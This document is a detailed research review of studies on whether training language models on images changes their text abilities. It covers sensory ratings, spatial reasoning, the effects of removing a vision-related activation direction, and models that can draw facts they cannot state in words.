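People may write less about how things smell or feel than about which things are animals. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered seven general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, along with six senses and the use of five parts of the body. At first the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead, for example, how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it.

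As a benchmark, the team used the agreement between one person and another. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another:

| Features | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. Gemini's zeros show that image training is not enough to match people on these features. To look for a more specific effect, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlates with people's ratings of visual experience. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy a word is to picture and 0.01 for taste. These correlations explained 70% of the variation across features in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5,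 and 26% for Gemini over PaLM.

A general improvement should help with every feature, so the larger gains on visual features are some evidence that images matter. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than image training, and the companies have published little about how they trained any of these models. The visual features may also have improved most partly because GPT-3.5 had more room to improve on them. Its ratings of how exciting words are already had a correlation of 0.64 with people's, about the same as the 0.62 between two separate sets of human ratings. For concreteness, which is closely linked to vision, GPT-3.5 reached 0.71 and GPT-4 reached 0.93, the same as the correlation between the two sets of human ratings.

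Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4. This result makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's advantage to images.

Language models also find it easier to rate a feature on request than to bring it up unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. None of the 21 language models tested gave answers that correlated above 0.37 with people's, compared with a human ceiling above 0.9. The researchers did find internal features related to the senses, feelings and social life in Google's Gemma models. As with categories, a model may hold information about human experience that it does not use as people do.

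### Spatial reasoning from descriptions

Spatial reasoning is another area where pictures might help, because a description of a room often leaves the reader to work out the layout. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, turned images of homes, streets, games and robots at work into text, with distances and angles, and collected 3,892 questions about them. People scored 74.4% and random guessing would score 27.3%. Here are two matched pairs from the Qwen2.5 family:

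| Type of question | 3B backbone | 3B with vision | 72B backbone | 72B with vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall layout and mapping | 27.9% | 21.5% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Navigation and planning | 45.4% | 40.9% | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Viewpoints and geometry | 35.1% | 40.6% | 53.2% | 53.5% |
| Handling objects and fine detail | 32.9% | 39.1% | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| Logic and consistency | 27.1% | 25.6% | 33.3% | 34.9% |
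| All questions | 34.8% | 35.5% | 42.6% | 45.5% |

The gain across all questions was 0.7 points for the smaller pair and 2.9 for the larger one. In a third pair, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and its backbone 37.9%. Scores on some types of question changed more, in both directions. The 72B vision-language model gained 15.5 points on spotting objects that appear or vanish inconsistently between views, but lost 9.6 points on judging directions such as north and south.

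Some other changes helped more than image training did. For example, letting the text-only Qwen3-4B reason in writing before it answered raised its score from 34.7% to 42.3%. Guo and colleagues used Qwen vision-language models to write some of the descriptions and questions, which might favour models from the same family.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports a similar advantage for models with visual training when a text describes changes of viewpoint, although performance was poor overall. But models can improve at spatial reasoning without images. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), models learned to turn descriptions into grids of keyboard characters. Afterwards they answered spatial questions better even when they did not draw a grid, and the improvement carried over to three other sets of questions.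 Part of the benefit of image training could therefore come from practice in working out layouts.

*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) includes the control that most matched pairs lack. The researchers took InternVL3-8B, a model that already handled images, and trained it further on one set of spatial data, with and without the pictures:

| Test | Before | Trained without pictures | Trained with pictures |
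|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 50.2 | 60.9 |
| MindCube-Tiny | 41.5 | 44.2 | 56.9 |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 28.2 | 36.4 |

Text and extra training steps alone produced 43% of the gain on VSI-Bench but almost none of the gain on MMSI-Bench. The size of this confound evidently varies a lot between tests. All three tests use pictures, so the experiment shows only that training on pictures helps a model answer questions about pictures. A similar experiment with text-only questions would show whether it also helps with text.

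### Which colour belongs to which object

The phrases "a red cup beside a blue plate" and "a blue cup beside a red plate" contain the same words. To tell them apart, a model has to bind each colour to its object. A photograph always shows a colour on something, so image training might give a model practice at this.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which visual training changed how models bind information internally, even on text-only tests, and helped them generalise. That work used synthetic tasks, so it leaves open whether the effect extends to ordinary writing. To test whether models use what they learned from images, Zhang and colleagues remove a vision-related direction while the models answer text questions.

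### Losses on ordinary text tasks

Image training can also make a model worse at text. Qin and colleagues judge that general tests provide more evidence of harm than of benefit. They cite a report by Molmo's developers that it scored below its Qwen2 backbone on text tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. An earlier model, FLAVA, gained about 8 points on a collection of language tasks, but only after its developers trained it on those tasks. Studies of grammatical categories and of how well models connect words to the physical world found no substantial difference.

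*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA was consistently less accurate and more over-confident than its Vicuna backbone on MMLU and on school science questions. A model is over-confident if, for example, it gives its answers an average probability of 90% but gets only 70% of them right. Qin and colleagues also tested a LLaVA model with a Vicuna backbone, and it gained 24 points on the questions about invented properties. Image training can therefore improve one kind of text task and harm another, and an average over many tasks may show little change.

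The drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that LLaVA has lost knowledge. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* attributes the problem to the missing image, since LLaVA learned to answer questions that came with one. The same over-confidence appeared with two other measures of confidence, so it doesn't depend on the measure, but this check cannot distinguish a missing image from damage to the backbone. The paper also tested supplying predicted activations in place of the image. If accuracy returned to Vicuna's level with unchanged weights, the knowledge must still have been there.

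*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* instead looks for a cause inside the backbone. It covers six matched pairs and nine text tasks, and links the losses to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning.

Some developers have cited such losses as a reason to freeze the backbone's weights while they add images, although freezing them also rules out any gains on text.

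## Removing a vision-related direction from models that are reasoning about text

A model trained on images could answer text questions about as well as its backbone but reach its answers differently. To look for such a difference, Zhang and colleagues find a direction that separates text from images in a model's activations, remove it while the model works on written problems, and see which kinds of problem the model then gets wrong. The model receives no images during the test, so any loss of accuracy comes from changing how it processes text.

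The ten models tested come from six families. Chameleon (two sizes), Emu3 and Liquid turn images into tokens in the same vocabulary as words. Qwen3-VL (four sizes) uses a separate image encoder. BAGEL and Janus-Pro are unified models that use different representations to interpret images and to generate them.

### Subtracting images from text

The direction comes from two averages:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

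Here μ_text is the average list of numbers for text and μ_image is the average for images. Dividing their difference by its length gives v a length of 1. For example, if μ_text is (1, 5) and μ_image is (4, 1), then μ_text − μ_image is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (−0.6, 0.8).

To remove the direction from an activation h, the team uses the usual projection formula with an added strength, α:

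h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Full removal uses α = 1. With α = 0.5, half of the activity along v remains, so the activation (0, 5) becomes (1.2, 3.4). The team makes this change to the residual stream after one layer or several, at every token.

These formulas don't refer to space, so if removing v harms spatial reasoning in particular, the model's activity along v must matter more for that reasoning than for other tasks.

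### Walking instructions and logic

The spatial tasks describe a scene or a movement in words. A typical question in the navigation task might be "Take three steps forward, turn around, take three steps. Do you return to the starting point?" The control tasks, such as working out whether "not True or False" is true, need only formal rules. Most of the tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of difficult text problems, and the team used 250 questions per task.

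The clearest contrast was in Chameleon-7B, when the team removed the direction after layer 5 (counting from 0). Navigation accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points and accuracy on boolean expressions rose by 5.6. The team subtracts the change on the spatial task from the change on the control task:

5.6 − (−27.6) = 33.2 points

They call this a double dissociation, but in the strict sense that would also need a removal that harms logic and spares navigation.

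The model's low starting score is a bigger problem. Navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but Chameleon-7B scored 42.0% before the removal and 14.4% after it. A model that lost its spatial ability and guessed would score higher than that, so the removal must also have made it give wrong answers systematically or stop giving valid ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that changes on such tasks partly reflect a shift in the answers the model tends to give. On another logic task, where the intact model had often given no answer, the removal raised the score by 24.7 points.

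### Could any direction do this?

In Chameleon-7B, removing any of 101 random directions made less difference than removing the vision-language direction. But removing a random direction also changes the activation less. At layer 5, the vision-language direction accounted for about 0.13% of the activation's squared length, and a random direction accounted for about 0.03%.

The team therefore ran an energy-matched control on the first eight layers. They scaled each of 20 random removals to change every activation by the same distance as removing the vision-language direction did. The random removals gave an average difference of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Removing the vision-language direction gave a difference of 15.2 points, which is 4.8 standard deviations higher. So the effect depends on which direction the team removes, not just on how far the removal moves the activations.

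The size of the effect is less certain. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points in one run but 13.2 in a second. Removing it from the first eight layers gave differences between navigation and boolean expressions of 32.0, 25.4 and 20.0 points in three runs. The team chose layer 5 because the effect was largest there, and picking the largest of many noisy results tends to overstate an effect.

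### Taking another point of view

Perspective-taking questions avoid the problem of low starting scores. They describe a scene, ask how it looks from somewhere else and offer four answers, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 69% of the harder version correctly, but only 26% after the vision-related direction was removed. It still gave complete answers almost every time, so wrong answers, rather than missing ones, explain the drop. Removing random directions instead, in five tests, changed the scores on this kind of question by no more than four points.

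Performance on mental rotation and paper folding also fell, but removing the direction from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made many of its answers incomplete. Chameleon-7B could not do any of these tasks well enough to test.

The team then tried tasks that involve no spatial layout:

| Task | Model | Before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking, harder version | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.7% | 26.0% |
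| Recall colours and materials from a description | Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 96.0% |
| Recall colours and materials from a description | Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 29.0% |
| Track an object's colour through 3 repaintings | Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 79.3% |
| Track an object's colour through 12 repaintings | Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.0% | 44.0% |

In the 8B model, removing the direction hardly affected memory of colours in a still scene, but it did affect how well the model kept track of changes. In the 32B model, it also destroyed simple recall of colours and materials, which stayed at 100% when random directions were removed. The direction therefore matters for more than space, which is why Zhang and colleagues call what depends on it "vision-shaped". They do not claim that the models form mental pictures.

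Removing the direction hardly changed navigation performance in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the 32B model, it lowered performance by 13.4 points in one test and raised it by 39.3 in another. The main comparison for the Qwen models is instead between questions about arrangements of coloured objects and puzzles about who is lying. In the 8B model, removing the direction from the first nine layers lowered accuracy on the object questions from 81.3% to 52.7% and left accuracy on the lying puzzles almost unchanged. The team also scored seven tasks for how much they call for spatial imagery. After adjustment for difficulty, removing the direction hurt performance more on the more spatial tasks in six of seven models, all except Qwen3-VL-8B.

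### Where the effect peaks

| Model | Layers with the largest effect | Strength α | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 5 | 1.0 | 33.2 |
| Emu3 | 3 and 24–31 | 0.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| Liquid | 27 | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| BAGEL | 21–27 | 0.5 | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 22–28 | 0.7 | 8.0 |

The Qwen figure comes from the coloured-object questions and the first nine layers together. The team also built the direction differently across models, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

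Zhang and colleagues argue that the effect peaks near the layers where visual information enters the language model. This roughly fits Qwen3-VL, which receives image tokens at its input and adds more image features at its first three layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), a little before the peak.

Liquid does not fit this pattern, because it receives images at the input but the effect peaks at the last layer. *Liquid* (2024) describes adding 8,192 image tokens to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-7B and continuing its training. The last layer's output is used directly to compute the scores for the next word, so removing a direction there may change which answer the model gives more than how it works out the route. Janus-Pro and BAGEL also receive images at the input, and their effects also peak late. Late peaks could have more to do with producing images than with receiving them, although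 Chameleon-7B can produce image tokens too and its effect peaks early.

### Was the direction there before the images?

If image training created the model's dependence on this direction, removing the same direction from the text backbone should do little. If the dependence already existed, the backbone should suffer as well. The team took directions from models that handle images and removed them from text-only models:

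| Source of the direction | Text-only model | Effect in the text-only model | Effect in the source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | LLaMA-7B | Navigation −2.0 | Navigation −27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of 18.5 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | Difference of about 34 | Difference of 30.0 |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B | Navigation −5.3, no selective effect | Difference of 16.8 |
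| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM 7B | Difference of 2.4 to 3.6, like random directions | Difference of 8.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that image training introduced the dependence in Chameleon and amplified an existing one in Qwen. The gap between 27.2 and 2.0 is weaker evidence for Chameleon than it appears, because they do not show that Chameleon-7B started from LLaMA-7B's weights. *MoMa* (2024), which uses a similar design, describes Chameleon's training on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. If the two models were trained separately, the direction would need rotating before it could work in LLaMA-7B. Without that rotation, removing it would probably have no effect, even if LLaMA-7B had the same mechanism. Zhang and colleagues themselves call transfer between model families "null by default rather than informative".

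BAGEL and Janus-Pro offer better evidence, although the team groups them with transfers to unrelated models. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports building BAGEL from Qwen2.5, and *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-LLM as the base model. Removing the direction had no selective effect in either original language model, so the dependence on it probably developed later. However, long training could instead have moved an existing mechanism to a different direction.

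In Qwen, the dependence clearly existed in the text-only models, but the figures do not show that it grew. The 18.5 and 34 points come from two different text-only backbones. The only before-and-after pair is Qwen3, where the difference was about 34 points in the backbone and 30.0 in the vision-language model. The effect became more specific, though, because removal also lowered the backbone's scores by about five points on every task but did not harm the control tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B.

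Part of the argument for growth is that the effect, compared with random directions, was far larger in Qwen3-VL-32B than in the smaller versions and covered about 11 layers instead of four. But this compares large models with small ones, not models before and after image training. The team also warns against reading the 32B figure as an effect size, because the random directions varied very little in that model.

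The Qwen result makes it unclear whether the direction is named correctly. According to its documentation, Qwen2.5-7B learned only from text, yet it depends on a direction that a later model uses to separate text from images. One explanation, from *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is that language models develop knowledge about the visual world from text, and later image training can draw on it. The later model may have learned to represent images using a structure that already carried such knowledge. The direction could also reflect some other property of text that spatial problems need and image tokens lack. Qwen2.5 is a safer example of a text-only model than Qwen3, because Qwen3's developers have not fully published its training data.

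### Directions from interpreting and generating images

In BAGEL and Janus-Pro, the direction subtracted can be either the average for images the model is interpreting (the understanding version) or the average for images in the form it uses to generate them (the generation version). In BAGEL, removing the generation version gave a difference of 16.8 points. Removing the understanding version gave −10.9, meaning that scores fell slightly more on the control tasks than on the spatial ones, though this could be chance. On a separate test of finding a path between places, removing the generation version lowered the score by 12.4 points, and removing the understanding version lowered it by 0.4.

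Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of training organises information. They measured how the difference between text and image activations varied across examples and identified the main pattern in that variation. The understanding direction was closely aligned with this pattern, with an average cosine of 0.94 over the relevant layers. The pattern accounted for 53% of the variation, so it probably carries many kinds of information, and removing it would harm more than spatial reasoning. The generation direction had a cosine of only 0.42 with its own main pattern, which accounted for 19% of the variation. In their account, learning to generate images concentrates spatial information in a narrow direction, while learning to interpret them leaves it mixed with other information.

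This is plausible, since a model that draws a cup beside a plate has to place both, but a model can often answer a question about the cup without locating the plate. The team has not tested it by training the same model with and without image generation. They also tested whether spatial information is more spread out in the understanding route, by removing up to 32 of the route's main patterns at once. Removing 16 lowered scores by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and 32.3 on the control tasks, so the damage was not limited to spatial tasks.

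"Generation path" also refers to where the team measured the direction, not to the path the text takes. According to Deng and colleagues, BAGEL has two sets of weights that share attention. One handles text and the images BAGEL interprets, and the other handles only the image data used for generation. When BAGEL processes walking instructions, the team removes the generation direction from activations in the set that handles text. The result therefore does not mean that BAGEL runs its image generator to work out where the walker ends up.

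The generation direction is not purely spatial either. In one experiment, removing it lowered BAGEL's navigation score from 58.0% to 3.6%, but it also lowered the average on control tasks from 77.6% to 44.0% and the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points. The difference between removing this direction and removing the other one also shrank on longer spatial problems. On questions that required nine steps, removing either direction lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, though BAGEL had answered only 19% of these questions correctly to begin with.

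The contrast between the generation and understanding directions is mainly a finding about BAGEL, since Janus-Pro gives weaker support for it. Chen and colleagues built Janus-Pro with one image encoder for interpreting images and a separate image tokeniser for generating them, both connected to the same transformer. In this model, only the generation direction passed all of Zhang and colleagues' main checks. But in a run covering 27 tasks, removing the generation direction lowered the navigation score by 28.7 points, and removing the understanding direction lowered it by 24.0.

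### Reading where the walker ends up

The claim that both routes encode spatial information is based on probes. In BAGEL, a probe given only the activity along the understanding direction distinguished navigation questions from boolean expressions with 73% accuracy. The questions and expressions use different words, so this result is weak evidence that the direction encodes spatial information.

A second set of probes avoids that problem by using only navigation questions. The team wrote a program to follow each set of instructions and record where the walker stopped. Probes on the full activations predicted whether the end point was ahead of the start or behind it. They were right 83% to 90% of the time across the ten models, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. In BAGEL, text passes through the same weights whichever direction the team studies, so this result shows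 that its text activations contain the information but cannot link that information to one route.

In most of the models, the probe worked best at the very start of the network, before the model could have followed the instructions step by step. The probe may therefore rely partly on simple cues, such as how often the text mentions going backwards. The distance from the starting point was readable mainly in later layers, which is better evidence that the models calculate it.

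The probe read end points most accurately from Emu3, at 90%, yet Emu3 answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. But if the probe relies on word cues, Emu3 may never have computed the end point in a usable form.

The directions with the largest effects were mostly poor at revealing where the walker ended up. Along Qwen3-VL-8B's direction, a probe could tell navigation questions from logic questions only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 83%. The vision-language direction therefore differs from the directions for squares in Othello-GPT, where researchers could edit one square and predict which moves would change. Removing the vision-language direction can make a model fail, but researchers cannot use it to make the model answer as if the walker had stopped somewhere else.

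### Nine ways to build one direction

The researchers computed the direction differently for each model. For Chameleon-7B, they averaged the input embeddings of text tokens and of image tokens. This method had no effect in Emu3, so they used activations from inside the network instead. In Janus-Pro, the first method failed because the image embeddings it used never change during training, and the second made the model answer "Yes" to everything, but a third method worked.

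Chameleon-30B required the most attempts. Removing directions constructed in seven different ways showed no selective effect. The eighth direction was constructed without images, as the average activation for navigation minus the average for boolean expressions. Removing it produced a difference of 16.7 points, and a difference of 6.3 points on tasks not used to construct it.

The team then built a ninth direction by passing real photographs through the model's own image tokeniser, as in normal use. Removing this direction from layers 12 to 23 lowered the navigation score from 57.6% to 24.0% and left boolean expressions at about 55%. Most of the failed recipes never gave the model a real image, which is a good reason to prefer this one. But trying recipes until one works makes a chance finding more likely, and the team compared the result with only three random directions.

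The same method also worked in Chameleon-7B, although the new direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the original. Chameleon-7B therefore has at least two fairly different directions that separate text from images, and removing either one harms navigation. This makes it hard to single out one as the vision-language direction.

For several other models, the team had used images of random coloured dots or made-up image tokens. They repeated the main test with real photographs in four of these models. All four still showed a selective effect, although Emu3's disappeared in the last layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference grew from 30.0 to 79.3 points.

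The team removed the direction fully in six of the ten models. For others, they looked for the smallest removal strength, α, that gave a stable selective effect, at first choosing and testing α on the same questions. When they chose α on half the questions and tested it on the other half, the effect held for Emu3 and Janus-Pro. Liquid remained very sensitive to α. With the direction removed from layers 21 to 27, raising α from 0.50 to 0.55 cut navigation accuracy from 44.8% to 8.8%.

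### Depending on a direction and reasoning better

Suppose a backbone and its vision-language model both answer 60% of spatial questions correctly, but removing the direction lowers the backbone to 58% and the vision-language model to 35%. Image training would then have changed what the model relies on without making it more accurate. It might also have made the model more fragile, by making a skill that many directions had supported depend on just one.

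Strengthening the direction did not show a benefit either. It lowered Chameleon-7B's navigation score at every strength tested and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on coloured objects by at most 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest the models may already use the signal as fully as they can.

Testing whether training on images improves accuracy requires comparing intact models. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), adding image data to a fixed amount of text improved answers to written questions about mazes and maps, mostly in the larger models.

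*Seeing to Generalize* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite on binding, describes how image training can change the method a model uses. Suppose a text mentions a red cup and a blue plate, then states that the cup is Ana's and the plate is Ben's, and a model must identify the red object's owner. The model could rely on position, giving the first owner because "red" came first, or it could follow the objects, going from "red" to "cup" to "Ana". Relying on position fails if the text lists the owners in a different order. In controlled experiments, training on text alone encouraged models to rely on position, while further training on images shifted them towards following the objects. The paper attributes the models' better performance on unfamiliar and longer texts to this shift, and reports similar changes in large vision-language models.

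## Models that can draw what they cannot describe

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found in *Modal Aphasia* that a unified model often cannot express in words what it has learned from images. It can reproduce a picture from memory and still describe the same picture wrongly. The name is an analogy to aphasia in people. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues suggested that learning to generate images gives BAGEL spatial information that it also uses on written problems.

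### A film poster from memory

In August 2025, the team asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5, to produce the American posters of nine famous films and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The team gave it only each film's title and year, plus the artist's name for some films, and it did not search the web. Claude Opus 4.1 compared the results with the original posters and turned the details into a checklist for each film. The team repeated the grading three times and corrected the checklists by hand. On average, the images failed about 6% of the checklist entries and the descriptions failed 45%.

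The poster for *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* shows what kind of mistakes these were:

| Original poster | ChatGPT's description |
|---|---|
| Harry holds the Sword of Gryffindor | Harry holds a lit wand |
| Dobby's face is in the lower left corner | A giant Dobby is in the far background |
| No Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy or Fawkes the phoenix | All four are present |

The generated image met 16 of the 17 requirements for this poster, and the description met 10. The description also added four characters, all of whom appear in the film, so the model may have filled gaps with what it had learned about the story.

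The checklists make the gap look a little larger than it is, because the team built them partly from the mistakes. When a description wrongly added Snape, the team added the entry "Snape is not present". The images never added a character, so these entries counted only against the descriptions. The gap remains without these entries. In the one grading run for which Aerni and colleagues give full counts, the descriptions failed 43 of the other 122 entries (35%) and the images failed 6 (5%).

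The team also chose posters that ChatGPT could reproduce well, and kept the most accurate image when it offered several. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can describe what it can draw, but it means the error rates don't show how common the problem is. Image models from Google and xAI could not reproduce the posters at all, so this part of the evidence comes from one system. Outsiders don't know how ChatGPT works, and it might pass its requests to a separate image generator. The team argues that text and images probably share a representation, because ChatGPT is good at editing images.

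### Invented faces and invented words

To control what the models had seen, Aerni and colleagues trained two open unified models on new material. The models were Janus-Pro and Harmon, a smaller model that builds up an image over several steps. The first set of material was 600 portraits of fictional people, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options. Each person had an invented name, and the models learned to produce the right portrait from the name.

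Afterwards, the team asked for each portrait again, along with answers to multiple-choice questions such as which eye colour the person has. The answers were about a third as accurate as the portraits, and barely better than the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

The second set used 840 simple images, each with a shape in one corner of a patterned background. Every shape, position, colour and pattern had its own invented word; for example, "leamasifer" meant a triangle. The team held back a fifth of the combinations, and both models drew these accurately too, so they had learned what each word contributes to a picture rather than just memorising whole images. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97% of its images, but when asked which corner a word referred to, it scored below the 25% chance level. When asked about shapes, it scored about 23%, where chance was 14%.

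### Is this a failure of communication?

These experiments exclude several simple explanations. Choosing "blue" from a list should be easier than painting blue eyes, so task difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. The team trained only the language backbone and froze everything else, so the models cannot have stored the new faces in a separate image generator. Both models scored about as well as before on a short set of exam questions, so training did not ruin their general ability with text. Harmon was weak at text to begin with, but it did much better than chance when the question itself described the person, with the features written in German so that the model could not simply copy them.

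The direction of training remains a possible cause, because the models were trained to produce images from names but never descriptions from names. Language models have a similar problem within text, called the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A. Aerni and colleagues think the two problems have a similar cause, because a web page is more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a detailed description of the poster.

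This is a failure of communication only if the model computes the eye colour when it reads a question about one of the invented people. The backbone might compute the colour at the person's name, without the later layers using it to choose a word. Or it might compute the colour only while producing an image, so the later layers would have no colour to use when answering in text. Aerni and colleagues tested only the models' outputs, which cannot distinguish these cases because the text answers would be wrong in both.

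Researchers could help separate the two by probing for eye colour at the name in a written question. If the probe worked, they could swap the activations for two names and check whether the eye colours in the portraits swapped while the written answers stayed the same. For now, the result shows only that these features are not generally available in the way Gurnee and colleagues found some concepts to be in Claude, where one swap changed the answers to many questions.

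The gap also has a practical consequence, since a safeguard that developers train only on text may not cover what a model can draw.

### Facts that appear only in pictures

In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (October 2026), Li, Hong and colleagues tested whether further training can connect the two abilities. They made up 350 facts about an imaginary world, such as the number on a player's jersey, the shape of a badge, or which of two countries is larger. Each fact appeared in about 25 training images, with prompts that named the player or the badge but never stated the fact. They trained the unified models BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and GLM-Omni on these images, then asked them about the facts in writing.

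| Model | Correct in images | Correct in words | In words, after written questions about other items | In words, after examples that also include drawing | After drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Guessing would score about 16% when the answers are given in words. The first two columns of results cover all 350 facts, and the other columns cover the half for which the models never saw a written answer.

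Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passes directly from images to words, but the evidence for this is thin. Only SenseNova-U1 did better than guessing on average. Its best category was the size of countries, where it got 34 of 50 right, compared with 25 expected from guessing. This was the clearest success among 21 combinations of model and category. In a more striking failure, SenseNova-U1 drew the correct jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it in words.

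The results changed when the team added written questions and answers about half of the items and tested the models on the other half. SenseNova-U1 then answered every country question correctly and got 68% of the badge shapes right, compared with 50% and 20% for guessing. The images were the only source for those answers, so the model had used information from them to answer in words.

All three models still scored zero on jersey numbers and book titles. A badge has one of only five shapes, and questions about other badges would cover all five, but a jersey can have any of 100 numbers. Practice with other items may therefore help a model connect a visual feature to a word only if the model has already practised giving that word as an answer.

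In a third version, the team added examples in which the model draws the item, examines the drawing and then answers. This raised the average for all three models, most for GLM-Omni. When the team kept these examples but stopped GLM-Omni from learning to produce the pictures in them, its average fell from 26.9% to 13.7%. So learning to draw was part of what improved its written answers, even though it drew nothing during the test. But the team trained each version from the original model with all the data mixed together, so the extra examples may have changed how the models stored the facts, rather than making facts they had already stored easier to use.

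The last column of the table shows the results when the models could draw before answering. When asked for the number on Dulmark's jersey, SenseNova-U1 normally described the name across the shoulders and answered 69. When it drew the jersey first, the picture showed the correct number, 31, and the model read it off. Information that had not passed internally from the model's image generation to its text answer got there through the drawing. Aerni and colleagues had proposed this kind of remedy, but telling ChatGPT to visualise a poster first did not help, because that version could not produce images as part of its reasoning.

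### Learning a colour by painting it

Both studies started from models that were already trained, whereas *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, describes models trained from scratch on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one concept, such as "yellow", from all the captions and questions in the training data but kept it in the prompts for generating images. Such a model could draw a yellow object on request, but it answered questions about yellow objects no better than a model that had never encountered the colour.

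This test is easier than Li and colleagues' in that the model is given the picture. But the model had never been trained to give "yellow" as an answer, which could explain some of the failure. Shape, size and spatial relations gave the same result. Image generation helped only with counting, and only slightly.

Learning to paint a colour did help models learn to recognise it faster later. When the researchers added the missing concept to the training data, models that could already draw it had an average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher over the next 2,000 training steps than models new to it. This is better evidence than Li and colleagues' mixed training that a model can hold visual information it cannot yet use in its answers, because here the models learned to draw the concept before they were trained on questions about it.

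The same researchers found that adding up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data to 50 billion tokens of text made little difference to scores on language tests. In another experiment, models that also learned to generate plain coloured backgrounds predicted text slightly better than models trained on text alone, while models that learned to generate real photographs predicted it slightly worse. A plain background contains almost no information about the world, so the improvement cannot have come from visual knowledge. These differences are small, and the researchers used a single random seed throughout, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary between runs.

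### Drawing the steps of a problem

Drawing can also help a model work something out. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that start from a picture and require the model to track how the scene changes. The team trained BAGEL on worked solutions in up to three formats. One left out the intermediate states, another wrote them as text, such as coordinates or grids of symbols, and the third drew each state as an image.

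In one paper-folding problem, someone folds the top half of a sheet down over the bottom half, folds down a corner and cuts a hole. The model has to count the holes in the unfolded sheet. It first draws the sheet with the corner unfolded. The hole was not on that flap, so there is still one hole. It then draws the top half folded back up, which adds a mirror image of the hole, and answers "2". Each drawing becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model does not have to keep the whole layout in its activations or put it into words.

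Drawing improved accuracy on paper folding and on two other tasks that involve change. In the object-manipulation task, the model reads a series of instructions that add, remove or recolour objects, often specified by their position relative to others, and answers a question about the final scene. In the ball-tracking task, a ball bounces off walls and the model predicts which numbered hole it will enter. On paper folding, the version that drew needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match the version that wrote its states down.

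That saving is smaller than it sounds, because an example with a correct picture of every step contains much more information than one with text. Wu and colleagues did not test written states for ball tracking and object manipulation, because they judged that the model could not calculate coordinates precisely enough. The results for those two tasks therefore compare drawing the states with not recording them.

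To check whether BAGEL was simply poor at reasoning in words, the researchers compared it with a vision-language model built from the same Qwen2.5 language model and given the same written training. That model did about as well as BAGEL did in words and worse than BAGEL did with drawings. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, improved both approaches, but the gap remained.

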